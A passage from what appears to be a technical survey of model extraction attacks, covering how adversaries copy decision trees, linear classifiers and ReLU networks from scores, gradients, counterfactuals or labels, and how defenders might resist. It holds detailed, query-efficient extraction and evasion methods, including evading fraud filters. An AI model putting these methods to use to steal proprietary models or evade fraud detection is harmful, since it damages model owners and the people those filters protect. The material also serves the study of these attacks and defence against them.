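Equation solving fails on decision trees because every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, but the adversary can use that score to identify the leaf. Suppose an input with x₁ = 0.5 returns a confidence of 0.87, and changing x₁ to 0 or to 1 returns a different confidence. Binary search finds the values of x₁ at which the score changes, say 0.35 and 0.6, which are the leaf's edges along that feature. The adversary does the same for every other feature, then moves just past each edge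 to explore the neighbouring leaves.

BigML's service also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the score of the node where the calculation had to stop. The adversary first sent an empty input, which returned the root's score, then filled in one feature at a time until the reply changed. This identified the feature that the root tests, and the adversary could then work down the tree one layer at a time.

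| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf scores | Queries with complete inputs | Queries with incomplete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 21,808 |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 4,013 |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 1,150 |

When leaves of a decision tree share a score, the adversary can miss the split between them. On the steak survey, querying with complete inputs produced a copy that agreed with the original on only 92% of the test data, while querying with incomplete inputs produced a copy that agreed on all the test data.

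### Gradients

Some explanation tools show which features mattered by returning the gradient of the model's score, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature. For a linear score f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every input, so one query reveals all the weights.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to a neural network with one hidden layer of h units:

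f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each Aᵢ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per feature. Unit i is on when Aᵢ·x is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. The gradient is the sum of the vectors wᵢAᵢ for the units that are on, so it changes only when a unit turns on or off.

1. The adversary picks a random line through the input space. Each unit switches at one point on this line.
2. It uses binary search to find the first point where the gradient changes. The difference between the gradients on either side is wᵢAᵢ or its negative.
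3. It continues along the line until it has found all h switches.
4. It queries the value of f at 2h further points and solves linear equations to settle the signs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this recovers the function exactly, using on the order of h·log(h/δ) queries. The number of queries does not depend on the number of features n, because the adversary searches along a single line and has only h switches to find. Each gradient contains all n entries of a vector, so extra features make each answer longer but don't require more queries.

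With 20 hidden units, for example, the proof's bounds give about 720 gradient queries for a 95% chance of success, provided that no two of the vectors Aᵢ have an inner product above 0.5 in absolute value. The count is the same for 100 features as for 10,000. An adversary that sees only the value of f can estimate each gradient from about n values, which raises the count to roughly 72,000 for 100 features and 7.2 million for 10,000. Milli and colleagues call these membership queries, but each one returns a real number, so the comparison does not apply to an adversary that sees only labels.

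The theorem requires the vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than features. The 2018 proof also contains a sign error, which makes the searched stretch of line too short to guarantee a failure probability below about 2/(πh). Searching a longer stretch repairs the proof without changing the order of the count.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, reports an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a deeper network. A copy of an image classifier needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

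### One counterfactual can reveal a halfspace

A counterfactual is the nearest input that would have received the opposite label. A lender might use one to show a rejected applicant what would have had to be different. If the defender and the adversary measure distance in the same way, the counterfactual also solves the evasion problem. For general convex flagged regions, getting close to the minimum straight-line distance can take exponentially many label queries, but one counterfactual query returns the nearest accepted input. If the classifier accepts only one point, a counterfactual for any rejected point reveals the accepted point.

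For a halfspace, one counterfactual can reveal the whole classifier. Suppose the adversary queries the origin, the defender rejects it, and the nearest accepted point is (3, 4), at a distance of 5. Every point closer than that must be rejected too, so the boundary touches the circle of radius 5 at (3, 4) without crossing it. Only the tangent does this, and it is perpendicular to the radius:

3x₁ + 4x₂ = 25, or 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 5

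The same reasoning works for any number of features and any starting point off the boundary, so the adversary does not need to construct a query. A single ordinary applicant who receives an exact counterfactual and knows how the lender measures distance can work out the entire rule.

### How the distance function changes the count

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to locate the boundary whenever the distance is a differentiable norm. Under such a norm, the set of points within a given distance has no corners or edges, so only one hyperplane can touch it at any point. One label then shows which side the classifier accepts.

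Under ℓ₁ distance, the circle becomes a diamond. For the same halfspace, the smallest change that moves the origin to the boundary raises only x₂, so the query returns (0, 6.25). The diamond touches the boundary at a corner, and many lines could touch it there, so the adversary learns only that the boundary passes through (0, 6.25) with a slope between −1 and 1. A second query at (1, 0) returns (1, 5.5), and the two points determine the line.

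For n features and a norm that is not differentiable, Otto and colleagues give an algorithm that normally needs n + 1 counterfactuals. They conclude that such norms protect the model better, but their theorems cannot establish this because they show only how many queries are enough, not how many are necessary. For ℓ₁, a short argument does support the conclusion. If one feature has the largest weight, every counterfactual changes that feature, and the only new information is the size of the change. A halfspace has n unknown numbers, so fewer than n such answers leave infinitely many candidates. The protection is still slight, because with 64 features, 65 counterfactuals recover the boundary exactly, while labels alone take at least 837 queries to approximate it.

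An ordinary counterfactual lies on the boundary, so a tiny change could undo it. A robust counterfactual includes a safety margin, meaning that every point within distance ρ of it also has the opposite label. With straight-line distance and ρ = 1, the answer to the query at the origin becomes (3.6, 4.8). An adversary that knows ρ can move back one unit towards the origin and find the same boundary.

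Otto and colleagues pair each robust counterfactual with a label query, which doubles the number of queries for norms that are not differentiable, to n + 1 of each kind. They present this doubling as an extra layer of privacy. Most of the label queries seem unnecessary. If all the starting points are on the same side of the boundary, their robust counterfactuals lie on a hyperplane parallel to it, and the adversary only has to shift that hyperplane back by the known margin. The direction in which each point moved normally shows which side it started on.

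All these results assume that the defender returns the exact nearest point and that every feature can take any real value. They do not cover yes/no features or features that an applicant cannot change, such as age.

### Curved boundaries

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) extended the tangent argument to curved boundaries. Otto and colleagues, and Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, describe the method as using the closest counterfactuals in straight-line distance to approximate a convex region with a polytope, a shape with flat faces. If the accepted region is convex and its boundary is smooth, each counterfactual for a rejected input gives a tangent hyperplane with the whole region on one side. Several of these hyperplanes together enclose the region.

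In the plane, a few tangents approximate a curved boundary well. Ten evenly spaced tangents to a circle enclose an area 3.4% larger than the circle's, and a hundred reduce the excess to 0.03%. The approximation becomes much harder with more features. By a standard result in convex geometry, the error of the best polytope with k faces in n dimensions shrinks only as k^(−2/(n−1)). With 20 features, reducing the error tenfold takes about three billion times as many faces. Curved classifiers can therefore require far more queries than the one that reveals a halfspace.

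Dissanayake and Dutta also attack models whose scores cannot change too abruptly. Their guarantee depends on how fast the scores of the original and the copy can change. It does not apply to decision trees, whose scores jump at every split.

### Recovering trees and forests exactly

Khouna and colleagues recover trees with a stronger kind of counterfactual query. The adversary submits an input and a range for each feature, and the defender returns the nearest input within those ranges that has a different label, or reports that none exists.

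The attack begins with a box that covers the whole input space.

1. The adversary queries the centre of the box.
2. If a counterfactual exists, the features that changed show where the tree splits. The adversary cuts the box there and repeats the process on each part.
3. If none exists, the whole box has one label, and the adversary records it.

The reply in step 3 confirms a guess about infinitely many inputs at once, which label queries cannot do. It therefore acts as an equivalence query restricted to one box. When no boxes remain, the adversary has proved that its copy is exact.

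Khouna and colleagues judge the attack using competitive analysis, a method from the study of online algorithms, which must act before they have all the relevant information. An attacker who already knew the tree would still need some number of queries to prove it correct. The competitive ratio is the number of queries the attack makes divided by that number, in the worst case over all trees. This is similar to comparing a learner's queries with a helpful teacher's examples.

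Suppose a tree sends every payment with a high x₂ for review, and accepts or rejects the others according to x₁. If the adversary's first answer reveals the split on x₁, both halves still contain the split on x₂, and each half takes three more queries, for a total of seven. Splitting on x₂ first would take five, so the ratio is 7/5. The difference depends on having three possible outcomes. If the tree accepted every payment with a high x₂, or rejected them all, either order would take five.

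With s splits spread evenly over n features, the attack can take up to 2(1 + s/n)ⁿ − 1 queries, compared with 2s + 1 for the informed attacker. For 20 splits over 10 features, those counts are 118,097 and 41. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack of this divide-and-conquer type has a better ratio between the two counts, but other types of attack might.

The figure of 2s + 1 also seems too high, which makes the attack look better than it should. It includes a query to discover each split, which an attacker who knew the tree could skip. In the payment example, that attacker could confirm each of the three final boxes with one query, which would raise the ratio to 7/3.

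In experiments, the attack did far better than its worst case. It recovered decision trees with fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method, often by orders of magnitude, although the gap narrowed for large trees on the datasets with the most features. Khouna and colleagues also exactly recovered a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees and that Tramèr and colleagues had suspected would be harder to extract. The forest had 100 trees and about 6,900 nodes, and recovering it took an average of 130 queries. But the forest experiments used a single dataset with five features, three of them yes/no, so the thousands of nodes described a fairly simple function.

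### Explaining decisions while revealing less

Defending against these attacks conflicts with duties to explain automated decisions. Khouna and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU AI Act. Otto and colleagues cite the rules on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. Neither paper shows that these rules require an exact nearest counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues call counterfactuals a natural way to meet transparency requirements, but a less precise explanation might also meet them.

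The counting argument shows what a defender could gain by limiting what each answer reveals. Suppose a lender with 64 features gives only its decision and the name of the feature that mattered most. Each answer has at most 128 possible values, or 7 bits, so extracting a halfspace to within 0.0001 takes at least 120 queries. Rounding a score to two decimal places leaves 101 possible values and gives a similar bound of 126 queries. The adversary can always ignore the explanation, so no change to it can force more queries than labels alone would require.

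Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding class probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did much better than one using only labels. Rounding weakened the attack more on some decision trees, because it gave different leaves the same score.

Noise can help, depending on how the defender adds it. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues with differentially private counterfactuals, which contain enough randomness to limit what they reveal about any one training record. The fidelity of the extracted copies fell towards the level that the adversary reached without counterfactuals. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, simple perturbations of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

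An inexact explanation can even help some attackers. Khouna and colleagues also tested attacks that train a copy on the queries and their counterfactuals. These attacks usually worked better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and did not all lie next to the boundary. Their own attack relies on exact counterfactuals, so a defender who switched to approximate ones would block its proof that the copy is exact but make the cruder attacks more effective.

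Milli and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed measure of how good an explanation is. Without one, a theorem can establish how many queries an adversary needs when given a particular explanation, but not the minimum a defender must reveal to explain a decision adequately.

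## Neural networks as the hidden classifier

A neural network passes its input through one or more hidden layers of units, and a final layer combines their outputs into a score. Most units in this section are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return max(total, 0), as in Milli and colleagues' gradient attack. Here each unit's total also includes a constant called the bias.

The general bounds on queries are of little use for such networks, partly because their VC dimension is so large. Three ReLUs can produce a bump, a function that is positive on one short interval and zero elsewhere. A network with 3m units can therefore accept any subset of m separate points, so the VC dimension is at least m. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each is one of at most 2^3,200,000 candidates. The standard counting argument then guarantees an error below 1% after about 222 million random labelled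 examples.

A few hundred queries can be enough to copy a neural network closely. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues copied a classifier of house numbers using 250 queries and 73,000 unlabelled images. The copy agreed with the original on 96.4% of test images.

The bounds also exclude the computation needed to find a network that fits the answers, which can be infeasible even when few queries are enough. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory cannot quantify the limits of extraction.

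### What a copy has to match

An adversary cannot recover a network's exact weights from its outputs. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, and so does reordering the units in a layer. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define three weaker goals.

- Functionally equivalent extraction: the copy gives the same output as the original on every input.
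- Fidelity extraction: the copy agrees with the original as often as possible on inputs from a stated distribution. This is ε-learning, with ε as the rate of disagreement.
- Task accuracy extraction: the copy gives the correct answer as often as possible, whether or not the original does.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the original makes mistakes. If a fraud filter wrongly passes a certain kind of payment, a faithful copy passes it too. A fraudster planning an evasion wants the copy to reproduce that mistake, while someone who only wants a free fraud filter would rather have it corrected.

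An adversary who wants an accurate copy can train a new network on the original's answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this with an image classifier of 193 million parameters, whose five best guesses included the right answer 97.2% of the time. A copy trained on its answers for about 130,000 public images reached 86.2%. The same network trained on the public labels of those images reached 85.1%, so using the original's answers instead of the free labels raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

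Training does not produce an exact copy. In a test on pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues trained the copy from the same starting weights as the original, with the training examples in the same order. The two networks agreed on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in the graphics processor's arithmetic. An adversary who wants the same function has to calculate the weights directly, up to changes that don't affect the network's output.

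### Exact recovery in the worst case

Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for some networks, no method of exact recovery is efficient. In their construction, each of k features has three ReLUs that form a bump, a function that is positive only when the feature has one particular value out of p. Another ReLU adds the bumps and returns a positive number only when all k features have the right values. There are pᵏ possible combinations, and every query that misses the right one returns zero, so the adversary may need on the order of pᵏ queries.

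With 8-bit pixels, p is 256. A network that checks three pixels has only ten hidden units, but finding its one combination can take nearly 16.8 million queries. This is the class of classifiers that accept exactly one point, built out of ReLUs. Seeing the full score instead of a label does not help, although an adversary content with an approximate copy can still return zero everywhere without making a query. (The formula in the published proof makes each bump half as high as it should be, so for k of 2 or more the network returns zero everywhere. Doubling the bumps repairs the proof.)

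Jagielski and colleagues also show that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even for someone who has both networks' weights. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, as Lowd and Meek's did for halfspaces. An efficient method for exact recovery must therefore assume something about the network that rules out the hard cases.

### Finding the kinks

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, which puts a kink in the graph. The adversary can locate the units by finding the kinks.

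Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·max(x − 1, 0) − 3·max(x − 4, 0)

The adversary does not know these numbers but can see the value of f. It searches between 0 and 6.

1. Queries at 0 and 0.1 both return 0, so the graph there follows the line y = 0. Queries at 5.9 and 6 return 4.1 and 4, which gives the line y = 10 − x. The two lines meet at x = 10, outside the interval, so there must be more than one kink.
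2. The adversary splits the interval at 3. Queries at 3 and 3.1 return 4 and 4.2, which gives the line y = 2x − 2.
3. This line meets y = 0 at x = 1 and meets y = 10 − x at x = 4. Queries at those two points return 0 and 6, as the lines predict, so the kinks are at 1 and 4.

Eight queries are enough. The slope rises by 2 at the first kink and falls by 3 at the second, which gives the weights of the two units. The adversary cannot tell on which side of its kink each unit is active, because 2·max(x − 1, 0) and 2·max(1 − x, 0) both raise the slope by 2 at x = 1. But these functions differ only by the straight line 2x − 2, so with one hidden layer the adversary can pick either and add a straight line to compensate.

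With many features, each unit switches along a hyperplane, and the adversary searches along a random line for the resulting kinks in the output, as in Milli and colleagues' attack. Jagielski and colleagues estimated the slopes from ordinary scores instead of asking for gradients, and tested the attack on one-hidden-layer networks trained to read handwritten digits.

| Parameters | Queries | Agreement on test images |
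|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 151,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 301,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 602,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1,204,000 | 99.98% |

The attack takes about twelve queries per parameter, so copying the smallest digit-recognition network took slightly more queries than making the rough copy of the classifier with 193 million parameters.

On larger networks, occasional errors in the estimated slopes spoil the copy. Jagielski and colleagues reduced the damage by recovering the first layer directly and training the rest. For a network with 400,000 parameters, the copy agreed with the original 99.31% of the time after about 4.8 million queries. Every adversarial example they constructed using these copies also fooled the original.

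Jagielski and colleagues list several reasons why the attack does not extend beyond one hidden layer. In a deeper network, kinks from all the layers appear on the same line, and the adversary cannot directly control the inputs of units beyond the first layer. Small errors in one layer also grow in the next. The attack needs scores as 64-bit numbers, and they acknowledge that perturbing the scores, or returning only the label, defeats it.

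### What the recovery theorems assume

The search for kinks can fail even with one hidden layer. If a network's output is zero except for one narrow bump, binary search cannot tell which half of the range to search, as with the fraud filter that accepts only a narrow band of scores.

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* that an adversary can use queries to learn an approximate copy of any ReLU network with one hidden layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's expected squared error on Gaussian inputs is at most ε. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of features, the number of hidden units, the bounds on the weights and biases, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The theorem does not specify the polynomial, so it does not show that the attack is practical.

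The bound on the weights limits how much error a hidden bump can cause. With weights of about 1, a bump of width 0.01 rises to only 0.005 and adds less than one ten-millionth to the expected squared error. With larger weights, a bump of the same width can add enough error to matter, and the adversary then needs more queries. Such bumps are also why the number of queries grows with a power of 1/ε rather than with log(1/ε).

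The adversary compares slopes at evenly spaced points along a random line instead of using binary search. Chen and colleagues show that kinks crowd together on such a line only when some units are nearly alike, and that a much smaller network can then approximate the whole group. The adversary gets enough candidate units from the differences between slopes and combines them by linear regression.

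*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers a network's function exactly, provided the network is not degenerate. For one hidden layer with d₁ units and d features, the algorithm takes on the order of d₁·log(1/δ) + d₁·d queries, where δ measures how far the network is from being degenerate. For 784 pixels and 128 units, the second term is about 100,000, roughly the number of weights.

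Daniely and Granot's condition, called general position, requires, among other things, that no two straight pieces of the function along a coordinate axis follow the same formula. The bump violates this condition because the function is zero on both sides of it. They show that adding random noise of size at most 2^(−d) to each weight almost always produces a network that meets the condition and that an adversary can recover in polynomial time. They consider the condition mild because training starts from random weights.

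The theorem also makes the strong assumption that outputs are exact. Noise gives the two sides of a bump different slopes, so binary search works again if the adversary can measure the difference. But with 784 pixels the noise may be as small as 2^(−784), while a 64-bit score has 53 bits of precision. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that rounding may defeat the reconstruction and describe the work as mostly theoretical.

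Their three-layer network has two hidden layers and an output layer. A first-layer unit switches on or off along a hyperplane that runs through the whole input space. A second-layer unit switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses one of those hyperplanes. To tell which layer a unit belongs to, the adversary extends the plane it has found past the others and checks whether the network's output still has a kink there. Once it knows the first layer, it can choose inputs that send any non-negative values into the second, which reduces the problem to one hidden layer.

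This requires a first layer with no more units than there are features. It also requires that a small change in any first-layer output always affects the final output, which is true of most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Jagielski and colleagues' worst-case networks fail the second requirement because their only second-layer unit is off almost everywhere.

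### Deeper networks are hard even with queries

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of features can learn every network with six hidden layers, even if it can query the network's value at any point. This holds even when the adversary's copy may have an expected squared error of 1/16. The proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography.

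The networks that are hard to learn compute pseudorandom functions. Such a function has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its yes/no answers from coin flips. An adversary who could predict the answers to new queries could distinguish them from coin flips, so learning the function would break the cryptography.

About 150 queries would almost certainly single out a 128-bit key, but the adversary has no way to find it among the 2¹²⁸ candidates in a feasible amount of computing time.

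A pseudorandom function takes bits as input, but a network accepts any real numbers, so the proof has to show that an adversary learns nothing more by querying non-binary values. The network converts each feature to 0 or 1 according to its sign before computing the function. This conversion has to be continuous, so it is ambiguous in a narrow band around zero, where the network subtracts a penalty that does not depend on the key. The adversary could calculate the answer to any query from the function's value on the corresponding bits, so non-binary queries give it no additional information.

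| Hidden layers | What the adversary receives | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | values at chosen points | approximate copy in polynomial time | bounded weights, error measured on Gaussian inputs |
| 1 | values at chosen points | exact copy in polynomial time | general position, exact outputs |
| 2 | values at chosen points | exact copy in polynomial time | the same, plus the requirements on the two layers |
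| 2 | values at random Gaussian points | no polynomial-time learner for the whole class | hardness of learning with rounding, a cryptographic problem |
| 6 | values at chosen points | no polynomial-time learner for the whole class | decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption |

The two results for two hidden layers are compatible because the positive result lets the adversary choose its inputs and requires it to learn only most networks. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an adversary with queries can learn every network when the number of hidden layers is between one and six. The answer seems to depend on how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, which is a long-standing open question.

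The hardness theorem also does not guarantee that any particular deployed network is hard to recover. It shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks with six hidden layers, but nobody has shown that training on payments or photographs produces such networks. Most trained networks could still be easy to recover, and cryptographers have been testing this on deeper networks.

### Attacking a network like a cipher

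In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated a network's weights as the secret key of a cipher. Block ciphers and neural networks both alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. But cipher designers ensure that even a tiny input change affects many of the nonlinear steps, whereas a ReLU network is exactly linear around almost every input.

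Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov measured success by a bound on the difference between the copy's output and the original's, and by the fraction of inputs on which the difference may exceed that bound. Some of their copies were within 2⁻⁴⁵ of the original's output on all but a billionth of inputs.

Their method had to try every combination of signs for the units in a layer, which means 2⁶⁴ combinations for a layer of 64 units. This search was necessary because, beyond the first layer, a linear term can no longer correct for a wrong sign. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published an attack that runs in polynomial time but still uses exact scores.

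Researchers had regarded label-only answers as a defence against functionally equivalent extraction, and the example network shows why. If the network accepts inputs with f(x) above 3, it accepts values of x between 2.5 and 7. An adversary that sees only labels can find these two numbers but cannot work out the kinks at 1 and 4 from them.

With two or more features, the adversary can learn more from the labels. The decision boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a surface on which some unit switches on or off. The adversary can find the boundary by binary search and look for the bends. Several bends on the same first-layer hyperplane determine that hyperplane, and the adversary then works through the network layer by layer.

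*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) say in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the attack works only on limited models and takes exponential time. In 2025, Carlini and different colleagues claimed an attack that is polynomial in the number of units and layers.

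Ito and colleagues dispute that claim. The attack needs bends from every unit, and a unit produces a bend only where it switches between on and off. In trained networks, they found units that stayed on or stayed off throughout many queries. A unit that is always off doesn't hinder the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output, but a single unit that is always on can stop the attack, because it contributes to every later layer. If a unit switches off for only one input in a billion, finding such an input takes about a billion random queries on average. They report that the number of queries needed for some units grows exponentially with depth.

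When some units are almost always on, an attacker can use bends from the next layer to work out what those units contribute. The resulting copy is correct as long as those units stay on. Inputs that switch them off are so rare that the copy is nearly as good as the exact function for fidelity, but an adversary who needs the same output on every input still fails.

### The newest attacks and their limits

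The networks that cryptographers have recovered from labels are small. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each, or at most 96 hidden units. The attacks recovered every unit except those that were always or almost always off. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs. Those inputs look nothing like the images of digits and clothing used to train the networks, so the figure does not show how well the copies would do on real images.

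*Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a more accurate way to determine the signs from labels. Its experiments shrink each image to 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 64 features for digits and 192 for colour photographs.

Deep layers remain hard to recover even for an adversary with far more than query access. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack the network's gradients, the outputs of its hidden units and even its parameters. On their largest artificial network, the attack still recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer. When they replaced the ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative total instead of zero, it recovered between 51 and 57 units in that layer. A likely reason is that a leaky unit never completely blocks the signal from earlier layers.

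Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, extended the attacks to units that learn this fraction during training. Their adversary sees either the raw outputs or the probabilities of the top few classes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses another common assumption, that the adversary knows how many layers the network has and how large they are.

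Deployed networks often break several of these assumptions at once. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and on small or simple networks. The paper found that they did not apply to its own larger networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic and are convolutional, applying the same small set of weights across the whole image. The image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues imitated in 2019 had nearly 500 times as many parameters as the largest digit reader in their hybrid test.

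A fraud filter can be a small network with a few dozen features, so its size may not protect it. Limits on what the adversary can send and see would make it safer. The attacks need inputs set to many decimal places, but a payment form may accept only whole cents and a fixed list of countries. If the bank also returns only a decision, the adversary has to find every bend in the boundary from accepted and rejected payments, and may do better to train an approximate copy.

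## What a defender can do to prevent extraction

Most defenders train their classifier on labelled examples. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argue that this makes the classifier easy to extract. They prove that if the defender's hypothesis class is efficiently learnable, an adversary can efficiently learn whichever member the defender deploys, to any accuracy short of perfect. "Efficiently learnable" means PAC learnable with a number of examples and a running time polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

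The proof reuses the defender's own training algorithm.

1. The adversary collects inputs from the natural distribution and records the label that the deployed classifier gives each one.
2. The deployed classifier belongs to the class and makes no errors on these labels, so the best possible error in the class is zero.
3. The training algorithm comes within ε of the best possible error, so on this data it returns a copy that disagrees with the deployed classifier on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

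The adversary needs fewer examples than the defender. If the best classifier in a class of VC dimension d is wrong on 5% of real cases, the defender needs on the order of 600d examples to get within one percentage point of that error rate. The adversary's labels contain no errors, so it needs only about 100d examples to train a copy that disagrees with the defender's classifier on 1% of inputs.

Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea by training spam filters on the Enron email collection and giving an adversary the same training algorithm and some of the filters' decisions. The adversary's copies of both types of filter were good, and better for support vector machines than for naive Bayes. Vorobeychik and Li attribute the difference to the support vector machine being the more effective algorithm, which helps the adversary as well as the defender.

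### What the theorem leaves out

The adversary in the proof knows the hypothesis class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention a defence in which the defender answers queries with a model from an unexpected class, such as a decision tree when the adversary is fitting a halfspace. An adversary that suspects this can fit a more flexible model instead. Extraction is harder if the bank also uses features that the adversary cannot see, such as the customer's device history. Two payments that look identical to the adversary can then get different labels, and step 2 of the proof fails.

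The proof also gives the adversary inputs from the natural distribution and guarantees only that the learned classifier agrees with the deployed one on average over that distribution. The class of classifiers that accept exactly one of N points is easy to learn on average but hard to evade. It is therefore a counterexample to Vorobeychik and Li's claim that they have, for practical purposes, answered Nelson and colleagues' open question about which classes are easy to evade.

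A successful training run doesn't prove that a class is efficiently learnable, either. The definition requires an algorithm that works for every distribution, whereas a defender needs one that works only on its own data. Companies routinely train deep networks, although Chen and colleagues' hardness theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that learns every network with six hidden layers. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about such networks, even if retraining on their answers often works.

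Vorobeychik and Li contrast their result with Nelson and colleagues' finding that some convex classifiers cannot be efficiently reconstructed. The two results are compatible because the class of all convex regions is not learnable. Given any number of points on a circle, a polygon with some of them as its corners contains those points and none of the others, so the VC dimension is infinite. No fixed number of random examples is therefore enough for every distribution, whether the learner is the adversary or the defender. If the defender uses only regions with at most k flat faces, the VC dimension is finite and a moderate number of examples is enough, although finding a region that fits them may take too much computing time.

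### Classifiers that no efficient adversary can learn

The networks in Chen and colleagues' hardness theorem are infeasible to learn because they compute pseudorandom functions. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such a function from a generator that stretches a short random string into one twice as long. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the longer string from a truly random one.

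The defender keeps a secret key of, say, 128 bits. To label an input, it stretches the key to 256 bits and keeps the left half if the input's first bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. It repeats this for each remaining input bit, each time stretching the half it just kept, so a 64-bit input takes 64 stretches. The label is the first bit of the final string.

*When won't membership queries help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1995) extended this kind of hardness to more familiar classes. The proof treats the hidden classifier as a decryption device whose input is an encrypted bit and whose label is the bit itself. In a public-key system, anyone can produce labelled examples on their own by encrypting random bits, so an algorithm that learned from those examples would break the encryption. Membership queries would let the adversary decrypt messages of its choice, so the proof uses an encryption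 system by Naor and Yung that is secure even against an adversary who can do this.

According to the extended abstract, no polynomial-time algorithm with membership queries can predict the labels of Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits (networks in which every unit is a halfspace), or unions of several finite automata. The result assumes that at least one of three standard problems, such as inverting RSA encryption, is intractable. It is stronger than a proof that the adversary cannot identify the classifier, because it rules out every polynomial-time method of predicting the labels.

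A defender cannot get the protection of a pseudorandom function by training. If an efficient algorithm could find the right function from labelled payments, the adversary could run the same algorithm on the defender's answers. The defender therefore has to choose the secret key rather than learn it, and if the key is chosen at random, the function's labels are unrelated to whether a payment is fraudulent.

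The defender could instead use a secret key to change some of a trained classifier's answers. Suppose the classifier errs on 3% of inputs, and the defender uses a pseudorandom function with this key to flip the labels of 5% of all inputs. No efficient adversary can predict which labels are flipped, so its copy will disagree with the deployed classifier on about 5% of the inputs it has not queried. But the flips also raise the deployed classifier's error to about 7.7%. They look like random noise to the adversary, and many learning algorithms tolerate such noise, so the adversary may recover the original classifier, which is more accurate than the deployed one.

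The more accurate a classifier is, the harder it is to keep its behaviour secret. Two classifiers that each err on 3% of inputs must agree on at least 94% of them. An adversary with good labelled data of its own can therefore train a fairly faithful copy without querying the original.

### Switching between two classifiers at random

A defender can train two classifiers and choose between them at random for each query. Let Δ be the fraction of inputs on which they disagree, and let p be the probability of using the less accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li show that, even with unlimited data, the adversary's best copy has an error of

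Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

When the two classifiers disagree on an input, the defender gives one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so whichever answer the copy predicts, it is wrong with probability at least min(p, 1 − p). On all other inputs, the copy can always be right.

Suppose the two classifiers err on 7% and 5% of inputs and disagree on 10%. (Both are then wrong on 1%.)

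| Probability of using the worse classifier | Defender's error | Adversary's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5% |

Each percentage point of accuracy that the defender gives up raises the adversary's error by five points. If the defender puts weight β on the adversary's error and 1 − β on its own, switching is worthwhile when 0.1β > 0.02(1 − β), or β > 1/6. The five-to-one ratio holds up to p = 0.5, so an even split is best when β is above 1/6 and no switching is best when β is below it. At exactly β = 1/6, every p up to 0.5 is equally good. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising, because in earlier models the probability shifted gradually towards the better classifier.

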